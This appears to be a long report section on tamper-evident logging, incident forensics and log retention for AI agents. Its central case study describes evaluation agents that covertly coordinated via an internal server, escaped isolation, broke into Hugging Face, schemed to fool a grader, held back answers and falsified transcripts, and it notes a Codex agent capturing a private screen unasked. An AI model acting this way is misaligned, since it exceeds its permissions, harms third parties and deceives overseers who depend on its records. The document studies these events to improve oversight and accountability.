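Even with a real hash function, the chain has two weaknesses. If someone deletes events 4 and 5, the first three events still match their values, so the shortened log passes the check. As Nakrani (2026) points out in *AuditWeave*, a small open-source logging library, someone who controls the storage could also change event 3 and recompute everything after it. The new chain would end in 042 and be consistent. In both cases, the only way to detect the change is to have stored the original final value, 802, somewhere the culprit cannot reach.

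Bindschaedler and colleagues found a similar gap when they tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. Their basic chain exposed edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those made to the last event, because no later entry contained that event's hash.

Storing the latest value elsewhere can be very simple. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that controls an agent's permissions from a separate machine, lets the operator fetch the value at any time and suggests keeping it in locked cloud storage. Anything added to the log since the value was last stored is still exposed, so storing it more often leaves less of the log at risk.

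### Merkle trees and inclusion proofs

To prove that one event belongs to a chain, the operator must also supply data for every later event, which becomes impractical with a large log. A Merkle tree solves this problem. The operator hashes each event, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until one hash is left. This hash, called the root, depends on every event in the log.

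Suppose a log has eight events and a customer wants proof that event 3 is among them. The operator hands over event 3 and an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: the hash of event 4, the joint hash of events 1 and 2, and the joint hash of events 5 to 8. The customer combines event 3 with these hashes in order and checks that the result equals the root. The customer does not have to see the other seven events, which may concern other people.

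Each doubling of the log adds just one hash to the proof. The imaginary operator of the previous section produces two million events a day. Since 2²¹ is 2,097,152, a proof needs about 21 hashes:

21 × 32 bytes = 672 bytes

The day's full log is about 10 GB.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) showed how to use such trees for a growing log kept by an untrusted operator. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that a hash chain might need 800 MB to prove that a single event was present, while their prototype needed about 3 KB. They also gave an efficient way to prove that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Without this second proof, the operator could replace the log's history without detection and start again from a new root.

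Certificate Transparency applies the same ideas to the certificates that verify websites' identities. It records them in public, append-only Merkle logs and, according to *Right to History* (2026), now protects billions of them. The technique is therefore well proven, although its use for agents is new.

These measures help only if someone checks the log. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing", as Crosby and Wallach put it, because a log's keeper can alter anything that will never be checked without being caught. An operator should run the check automatically, on a schedule, and from a different machine than the one that holds the log.

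### Signatures and outside timestamps

Anyone can compute a hash, so a hash chain needs a digital signature to show who wrote it. The signature shows this only if nobody but the log writer holds the secret key. If the agent can read the key, the signature no longer shows who wrote the log. Signing every event would be slow, but the writer can sign the root of a batch, which covers every event in it. Even a well-guarded key does not protect the log from the key's owner, and Arslan concedes that whoever holds Janus's signing key could write a consistent false history.

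An outside timestamp makes it harder for an operator to falsify the log later. The operator sends the log's latest hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the current time and doesn't need to see the log. The signature proves that the log existed in that form by then. An operator could still write a false entry promptly, but it could not write one in June and pass it off as an entry from March. Publishing the hash also works, and Crosby and Wallach suggested printing it in a newspaper.

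A public deposit also prevents an operator from keeping two versions of a log, one for the customer and one for the regulator, each of which would pass its own integrity check. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, neither the chain nor the Merkle tree detected any of the ten duplicate histories, but comparing the histories with hashes already published on a blockchain exposed all ten.

A blockchain is rarely necessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves consider a hash chain and write-once storage enough for internal audits. Two companies that already agree on an auditor may find a timestamping authority or a shared public log cheaper and simpler. The case for a blockchain is strongest when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone to trust.

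### Unchanged does not mean true

Hash chains, Merkle trees, signatures and timestamps can prove that a record is unchanged, but not that it was true when written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated by investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations.

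Dai and colleagues gave a scaffold a hash chain and made it write false records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a model's reply, and in the other half it added an invented sentence. The chain passed its check every time, but comparing the records with the outside logs revealed the false records in all 28 runs.

A record can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. In one of Arslan's tests, a loan application for €40,000 contained an instruction to enter a smaller amount, and the model entered €4,000. Janus recorded that figure accurately and based its checks on it. An investigator would have needed the original application to discover the mistake.

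### What a small operator should pay for

Several recent systems have published measurements of their own overhead.

| System | What it adds | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Hash chain | 22 microseconds per event; 1.2 seconds to check 100,000 events |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Detailed event format, hash chain, Merkle tree and blockchain deposits | 48 microseconds per event, against 20 for plain logging; 512 bytes per event, against 272 |
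| Arslan | Signed entry saved before each controlled action | 5.4 milliseconds per action at low load; 66 milliseconds with 256 at once |
| Dai and colleagues | Independent second log | Extra storage of 1.08 times the original log, or 2.78 times as they stored it |

The systems' own designers took all of these measurements, using different machines and workloads, so the results show the rough scale of the overhead but not which system is fastest. Arslan's times may also be too low, because the test computer's virtual disk could report an entry as saved before it was.

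The overhead is small for the imaginary operator. Processing two million events a day at 48 microseconds each takes 96 seconds. A second log 1.08 times the size of the original would raise six months of storage from 1.8 TB to about 3.7 TB, which still fits on one ordinary drive. A 5.4-millisecond wait before a payment is hardly noticeable when the model may take seconds to reply.

Blockchain fees depend on how often the operator makes a deposit. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network with a deposit every 100 events, or about $46 a day for this operator. The same deposits on the main Ethereum network would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events. One deposit an hour on the cheaper network would cost about six cents a day but leave up to an hour of entries unprotected at any time.

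Staff time is likely to be the larger expense. Someone has to look after the keys, investigate mismatches and list the harmless differences that the comparison software should ignore. In one test by Dai and colleagues, the software flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records using the exceptions listed in advance, and only one after they extended the list.

A small operator such as the online shop should therefore start by sending its log to locked storage and comparing refunds with the payment company's statement every week. This guards against all four failures for the actions that matter most, and it requires no cryptography. A hash chain takes little effort and is worth adding if the shop sends the latest value each day to someone outside the business, perhaps its accountant. Saving an entry before the action is worthwhile for payments and deletions, but hardly for reading a file. The shop doesn't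 need blockchain deposits, which are better suited to companies that expect disputes with strangers.

Separate control is the hardest part for a very small business, where one person may administer the agent, the log and the backup. That person could alter all three, and so could anyone who stole their password. Giving the accountant the only administrator's login for the backup would make the log more credible than a more elaborate chain would.

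## Reconstructing an incident from the logs

An investigator explaining an incident should preserve the evidence, establish the time window, find every affected run, combine the records into one timeline and test possible causes, in that order, before anyone assigns responsibility. This order is easy to get wrong under pressure because the people who hold the evidence often also have to repair the damage.

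The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how each step works. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents worked in isolated environments without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running a program called Artifactory. Agents that were supposed to work alone used this server to leave one another messages and later to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents used this message board in July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

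On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed technical report on its own investigation, and METR published a detailed independent report by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

### Preserve first, then repair

Repairing a system can destroy evidence of the incident. Reinstalling a server wipes its files, and restarting an agent can discard part of its record. An operator can't always collect the evidence before it responds, but it can usually begin with steps that leave the evidence intact, such as disconnecting a machine, suspending an account or revoking a password. It should then turn off automatic deletion and copy the logs, the storage and the exact versions of the model and scaffold before it repairs anything.

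OpenAI followed this order when it found that agents had taken control of the Artifactory server on 5 July. It took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, then brought up a replacement the next day. The replacement started empty, so the live system no longer held the agents' earlier messages. METR saw only one transcript from before the change and no messages from the ten days leading up to it. OpenAI evidently kept more than it shared, because its chronology dates several earlier messages to the minute.

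Evidence left on a live system can also be dangerous. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. An operator should therefore copy such evidence elsewhere and then remove the original.

A late copy of a log is weaker evidence than an early one because agents may have altered the log before it was copied. The copy of the message board that METR analysed dates from 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete messages. METR found attempts to do this but no successful ones, and considers it unlikely that the agents changed the record much.

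The model involved in an incident is also evidence. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, a sensible security measure. But METR could not query it, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The team was therefore unable to rerun one of these agents without the message board to see whether it behaved differently. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access programmes for such tests in advance.

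### Set the window and find every run

A time window that covers only the harm will leave out its origins. OpenAI set METR's window at 26 June to 13 July, from the first time agents gained administrator access to the last significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own chronology runs from 20 April, when an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to the server, to 20 July. An investigator who began with the logs from 11 July would see a sudden break-in and miss that agents were using the server as a message board during training in May, two months before anyone outside OpenAI was harmed. It's therefore worth moving the start back until the suspicious behaviour no longer appears in the logs, and checking that it has stopped before setting the end.

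Finding every affected run is harder. Over its first two visits, METR's team worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. To estimate how much was missing, the team drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

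OpenAI then did a simpler search for any ExploitGym run that had accessed the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had, and brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more, leaving one with no known author.

The first search missed so much because it looked for signs the investigators already recognised. The second looked for any contact with a shared resource. A small operator can use the same test. The online shop, for example, could pick 50 refunds at random from its payment company's statement and check that each one matches a run in its log.

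### Build one timeline

To combine records from several sources, an investigator converts every time to one time zone, notes where each entry came from and marks which times are estimates. METR had to estimate most of its times because the transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each run. The team found moments when an agent saw the current time, for instance by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the times between them. It tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes. The method was much less reliable where known times were rare, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. A timestamp on every action, which takes up a few bytes, would have made this work unnecessary.

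Two sources can give different times for an event without either being wrong. The OpenAI and METR reports nearly agree on when agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers (16:07 and around 16:00 on 11 July), but they differ by seven hours on when the July message board began. OpenAI gives 16:01 on 8 July, while METR dates the first message on the main board to around 23:00. METR also describes an agent that made test entries for about seven hours before using one to ask for help, so OpenAI may have dated the board from the first test entry and METR from the first real message. A good timeline would include both times and state which event each one marks.

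A timeline should also show what people knew. The next table sets out the main warnings, as OpenAI describes them.

| Date in 2026 | What the records showed | Who saw it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team | OpenAI's report mentions no action |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the internal network | Responders, who traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
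| 4–5 July | A server outage, then signs that agents had administrator control | Incident responders | They replaced the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face, in transcripts and on the board | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | The attack continued until Hugging Face cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | OpenAI staff | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
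| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | Security staff, after an alert at 12:03 UTC | They began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 |

The reasons for inaction are much less clear than the warnings. OpenAI does not explain what the internal team did with its observation in May, or whom it told. It also gives no reason for the advice of 27 June, although the responders already knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. One plausible explanation is that hacking looked normal in a hacking test. If so, the alert was accurate, but the staff had no clear way to tell permitted activity from forbidden activity.

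On 5 July, responders dealt with a compromised server, removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes the agents had used. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered, though responders had found it eight days earlier. These fixes closed particular holes but did not address the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Agents were on the internet again shortly after midnight on 8 July.

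The attack itself went unnoticed for a different reason. It seems that no person or monitor was reading the transcripts, even though they often described the agents' plans openly. OpenAI already used monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it had concentrated them on its staff's coding agents and paid less attention to research runs.

On 19 July an alert finally led OpenAI to stop the evaluation, but stopping it took five and a half hours, during which agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems. The responders at first had no reason to connect the alert with Hugging Face, and they found evidence of a link only the next day.

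In May and June, people had already seen the important facts, but OpenAI lacked a reliable way to get them to someone who would stop the tests. More detailed logs would have made little difference in those months. In July, OpenAI also needed something to read the logs as they came in.

### Test possible causes

In the framework of Ezell and colleagues, system factors (such as training) and contextual factors (such as the task) make cognitive errors more likely, and these errors are the most immediate cause of an incident. A cognitive error can be a failure to notice something, understand it, choose a suitable action or carry that action out.

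"Cognitive" here refers only to flaws visible in an agent's output and does not imply that the agent thinks as a person does. Every cause the framework suggests is a hypothesis, and the investigator's job is to look for a record that could disprove it.

There is strong evidence that the agents' context contributed to the Hugging Face incident. Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible. In OpenAI's evaluations, models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. Long runs on impossible tasks therefore probably caused much of the behaviour, although these figures alone can't show how much the length of the runs and the impossibility of the tasks each contributed.

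System factors mattered as well. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had become more common over the training runs behind the research model. In one case, an agent gained access to a hidden program it was meant to recreate, copied it and received a reward. After the incident, OpenAI also gave agents ExploitGym tasks with the system prompt and scaffold of Codex, its commercial coding agent. In preliminary results, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of the original level. This experiment is better evidence of a cause than any transcript, because OpenAI changed the conditions and saw the behaviour change. But it changed the prompt and the scaffold together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

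The transcripts also show a cognitive error, which counts as a failure of understanding under the framework. Agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed that a grader would check how they had obtained each answer. They had worked out a general way to produce correct answers within hours, but held back from submitting them and looked for ways to fool the grader. METR understands that OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting what they had.

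Joining the attack was a different kind of error, a failure of decision-making. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. Stating the limit more clearly is unlikely to fix this, because these agents had already recognised it.

OpenAI and METR had access to many of the same records but still disagree about the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. METR concludes that agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, since many were already convinced that their tasks had no solution. METR supports its view with a detailed reading of the agents' reasoning, so its account of this attack is probably closer to the truth.

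The framework also has no obvious place for a supervisor who sees a warning and lets a run continue. Its three categories cover the agent and its surroundings. The aviation classification that inspired Ezell and colleagues has separate levels for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. For this incident, an investigator would need a fourth category for the people who supervised the agents and the rules they worked under.

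### How far an outside team could get

METR's investigation is a good test of what outsiders can learn from logs, because the team had far more access than most investigators could expect. The team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. It received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning and a copy of the board, from which it recovered more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so three people could not have read them all.

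The team gave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided for free. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. When the team asked another agent for a second opinion, it suggested that the third might have exaggerated the problem.

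METR expects that some errors remain. It warns that its AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and it cannot rule out that the analysts misled the team on purpose. The main sequence of events is still fairly reliable because OpenAI's separate chronology supports it. Figures such as the count of 700 agents that joined the attack are less certain because they depend on an AI model's classification of the transcripts.

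Some data was missing altogether. The team estimates that it had a little over 90% of the activity on the main board, and most transcripts lacked a small part of the run. A few agents also communicated in places that the team's copy did not cover. Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts, as the previous section explained.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that an outside process shut them down but does not know which, and OpenAI's chronology has no entry for the stoppage. If a person stopped them, someone at OpenAI may have noticed a problem a week before the alert of 19 July. The attack may instead have lost most of its force by luck, through a routine shutdown.

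OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version contained more than 100. It also removed some figures and details of how it had trained the research model. METR states that, apart from the redactions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers have to take this on trust, but they have much more reason to do so because METR could mark redactions.

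The scope is a more serious problem. OpenAI set the dates and agreed with METR on seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. It also left out three subjects that METR had previously said such an investigation could cover: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. The public therefore has an independent account of what the agents did but only OpenAI's account of what its staff did, which matters at least as much for assigning responsibility.

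METR also acknowledges that wanting AI companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

To its credit, OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps the team had pointed out, and those visits changed the findings substantially. METR learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their transcripts. Its report would have missed this if the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned.

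### Can software find the decisive step?

Researchers have tried to automate part of this work, which they call failure attribution. The software takes the log of a failed run and tries to identify the agent and the step that caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used benchmark for this task, Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

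They define the cause of a failure as the earliest decisive mistake. A mistake is decisive if the task would have succeeded had someone replaced that action with a correct one and the later steps adjusted accordingly.

The shop would have avoided the wrong refund described earlier if the support agent had written "refund the kettle", or if the employee had read the customer's message and refused the £264. Both mistakes were decisive, but under this definition the support agent's counts because it came first. This rule gives every failure one correct answer, which a benchmark needs, but it does not show that the employee was less to blame.

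The best method in the original study identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Later methods do considerably better. *FALAT* (2026) searches backwards through the steps that depend on one another. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the log to a language model and trains a smaller network to rank the steps from the model's internal activity. The table shows how often each approach found the exact step in the two parts of Who&When. One part uses teams of agents assembled by an algorithm, and the harder part uses a hand-built system. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from *AgenTracer* (2025).

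| Approach | Algorithm-generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without the correct answer to the task | 25.9% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, reading one step at a time | 32.0% | 19.0% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Jin and colleagues | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The studies used slightly different methods, so the small gap between the last two rows in the first column means little. None tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which might do better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another method, which identified the right agent in 72.3% of cases and the right step in 50.0% after a filter removed irrelevant parts of the log.

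Much higher scores exist, but they are hard to trust. Jin and colleagues reached 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark in which researchers planted the errors. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in that benchmark that can reveal the answer. In another benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a simple program that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, but did better than GPT-4.1 on the planted errors and worse on the natural ones. An investigator will mostly face natural errors, so the scores of 30% to 50% are probably a better guide.

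At that level, the software can suggest where to look but cannot determine the cause. On the hand-built system, *FALAT* came within five steps of the right answer in up to 53.4% of cases, which could save an investigator some reading in a long log. Human experts are slower. The three who labelled Who&When spent 84 hours on it, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers. People can agree fairly well even on longer runs. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled 486 failures in two groups, one averaging 29 steps and the other 120. At least two of the three agreed on 98% of the shorter runs and 92% of the longer ones.

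These methods would fail on the Hugging Face incident for a more basic reason. They work only when correcting one step would have prevented the failure. On 9 July, two agents independently broke out of their test environments in the same way, so correcting the first would not have stopped the second. With hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and repeating one another's work, there may have been no single decisive step.

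### From cause to responsibility

The logs showed that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, which models those agents ran on, and roughly how the attack developed. OpenAI's account of its alerts also shows that staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The main open questions are what the internal team did in May, why on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June, and what they would have needed to do to stop it.

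Even complete answers would not determine who was responsible, because a causal account includes people who did nothing wrong. ExploitGym's designers accidentally included impossible tasks. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, sold software with flaws that nobody had yet discovered. Hugging Face users had left their credentials where anyone could find them. OpenAI trained the model, gave many agents the same credentials and ran the tests without some of its usual safeguards. All of these parties contributed to the break-in, but few people would blame them equally. A court or regulator has to ask what each party had a duty to do, what it knew and what it could reasonably have done. The logs can help show what each party knew, but its duties depend on laws, contracts and professional standards.

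Cause and fault are also separate questions for the decision on 27 June to continue the evaluation. Stopping it that day would not necessarily have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it belonged to new runs that OpenAI started from 7 July. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would probably have had to keep the tests paused until it had dealt with the message board and the routes to the internet. The advice to continue could therefore have been careless even if it made no difference to the outcome. If the on-call staff were following the rules they had, it could also have contributed to the attack without being careless.

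OpenAI's planned changes offer a clue about those rules. The company now intends to specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test. It also expects teams to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. If staff had no such instructions in June, the managers who should have written them would bear more of the responsibility. Outsiders can't tell whether staff had them, because OpenAI has not published the earlier rules.

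An agent's reasoning is useful for finding the cause of an incident, but it does not shift any responsibility away from the people and companies involved. This is true even if the agent wrote "this is out of scope" before breaking into a company's servers, which would be strong evidence of guilt if a person had written it.

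## Setting retention periods and protecting privacy

METR's team could read what OpenAI's agents had done in June because OpenAI still had the transcripts in August. Every operator has to decide in advance how long to keep such records. The downside of keeping them longer falls mostly on people other than the operator, because the logs contain private information about the agent's users and anyone else the agent came across in its work.

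### What an agent's log reveals

A chat log contains what someone chose to type, while an agent's log also contains whatever the agent opened. If a tenant asks a chatbot how to word a complaint about a broken boiler, the log will hold the question and a draft letter. If the tenant asks an agent to send the complaint, the agent may search the mailbox for the landlord's address, open the lease and read other emails that mention the boiler. A complete log would then hold the landlord's letters, the tenant's bank details and perhaps a neighbour's account of an illness. The landlord and the neighbour never used the agent and probably don't know the log exists.

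An agent that browses the web can leave a similar record of the medical, financial or legal pages it read for someone. It may also record things that nobody asked it to look at. *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a user's Codex session in June 2026 in which the screenshot tool timed out. Codex then captured the whole desktop without asking and put an image of an unrelated private browser window into the transcript. The user noticed only by scrolling through the transcript at the right moment. This is one user's account, but the fault it describes is ordinary.

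Credentials are the most dangerous content in a log because a thief can use them to take actions as well as to learn information. A coding agent that prints a settings file while debugging can copy a working password into its log. An intruder could then use that password, just as OpenAI's agents used the keys that earlier agents had left on a server.

Users can also misjudge what they have deleted. If someone disconnects Gmail or Google Drive from ChatGPT, any data that ChatGPT already pulled into a conversation stays until they delete that conversation, according to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*. Deleting a chat also does not delete a file that ChatGPT saved separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

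### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep logs of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how much personal data companies may keep and for how long.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the operator monitor the system in use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the provider and the operator, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can override these duties.

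These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

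The GDPR, by contrast, has applied since 2018. Its data minimisation principle allows a company to hold only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and its storage limitation principle forbids keeping that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. Neither principle specifies a number of days, so each operator has to work out a period and be ready to justify it.

The AI Act and the GDPR conflict less than they seem to. Once the AI Act's duties apply, its six-month minimum will give the operator of a high-risk system a legal reason to keep its log, and the GDPR's right to erasure already has an exception for data that a company is legally required to keep. The AI Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, so an operator could not easily use it to justify storing every email an agent has read. The operator also could not easily use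 a six-month minimum to justify keeping the log for two years.

An operator in the EU must already justify what it keeps, but for the next year it cannot cite the AI Act as the reason. Other rules, for instance in finance, may still require records. Most agents will never be high-risk in any case. The online shop's refund agent probably would not be, so the shop would have to justify its records by its own need to settle disputes and investigate faults.

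### When a court overrides the schedule

A court can suspend a retention period. The New York Times and other news organisations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*).

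The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use of the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) lists the exceptions as Enterprise and Edu customers, and business customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected its request for reconsideration on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete chats because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

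OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) sets out the terms agreed by the two sides. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to dozens of listed website domains, wherever their users were. In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the remaining data from April to September.

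An agent operator should assume that the same could happen to its own logs, including the parts about people like the landlord and the neighbour. Only content that the operator never stored, or had already deleted, is safe from such an order. However, an operator cannot simply let deletion continue once it should expect a lawsuit, because the agreement left in place the ordinary American rule that a court can penalise a party for failing to preserve electronic evidence.

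### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar retention periods for ordinary use, but their periods differ more for flagged content and the most capable models. OpenAI's figures for ordinary use come from its 2025 response to the court order, and its policy on the newest models comes from *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* covers consumers, *How long do you store my organization's data?* covers businesses, and *Covered Models* sets the rules for its strongest models.

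| Customer or content | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |
| Business use through the API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs; some features store more | Up to 30 days; some features store more |
| Business chat products | The customer controls the period; deleted chats go within 30 days | The same; Enterprise customers can set a period of 30 days or more |
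| Zero data retention | No prompts or responses once OpenAI has processed the request | No prompts or responses once Anthropic has returned the answer |
| Most capable models | Zero retention remains available | At least 30 days, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible businesses |
| Flagged content | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, even under zero retention | Prompts and outputs for up to two years, even under zero retention; safety scores for up to seven |

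Legal duties can extend any of these periods. Anthropic's figure for the API is also uncertain, because its more recent *API and data retention* states that the company does not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. A business for which the difference matters should check its contract.

Zero data retention is harder to apply to agents than to chat because an agent usually needs to keep some data between steps. Anthropic excludes its hosted agents from zero retention and keeps their transcripts until the customer deletes them. Code that an agent runs on Anthropic's servers can leave data there for up to 30 days. Anthropic doesn't block customers with zero retention from using these features, so an engineer could take a company outside its privacy arrangement by switching one on.

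Some agent transcripts are kept much longer. Anthropic's Compliance API for businesses holds transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines in tools such as Claude Code. It keeps them for six years unless the business has set its own period.

A business that chooses zero retention should keep a good log itself. The developer will have no copy to compare it with, and a system message that the developer's server added may be permanently lost. A business that wants privacy from the developer therefore takes on most of the work of accountability.

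### The dispute over the strongest models

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for businesses that had zero retention with earlier models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one works. Each version can look harmless on its own, so checking requests one at a time without keeping them would miss the attack.

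In August, OpenAI accepted much of this argument but drew a different conclusion. It announced a test of Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. The content stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's policy.

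The two policies have since become more alike. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, due for release in phases from autumn 2026, which lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts. In both designs, zero retention increasingly means that the developer holds nothing it can read. The content is still stored, and a court could order the customer to hand it over.

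### Which evidence would survive

For a log to explain an incident fully, it has to reach back to the incident's origin as well as to the harm:

retention needed = days from origin to harm + days from harm to discovery

An alert led OpenAI to stop its evaluation on 19 July, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The first known misuse of the internal server was on 20 April, so OpenAI needed logs from 90 days before it stopped the evaluation.

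The table applies three retention periods to this incident and two others. The Australian case comes from *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June and that OpenAI discovered this in August. The last row covers a January 2026 incident that Anthropic found in August. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible delay before discovery.

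| Event | Age at discovery | 30 days | Six months | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Message board seen by an internal OpenAI team, about 26 May | 54 days | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| First misuse of OpenAI's internal server, 20 April | 90 days | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| Break-in at the Australian portal, June | 32 to 91 days | Lost | Survives | Survives |
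| Anthropic's incident, January | 182 to 242 days | Lost | Lost | Survives |

With 30 days of logs, OpenAI would have seen the attack but not its origins. Six months of logs would have covered everything except the January incident, because logs from January would have been deleted by 31 July.

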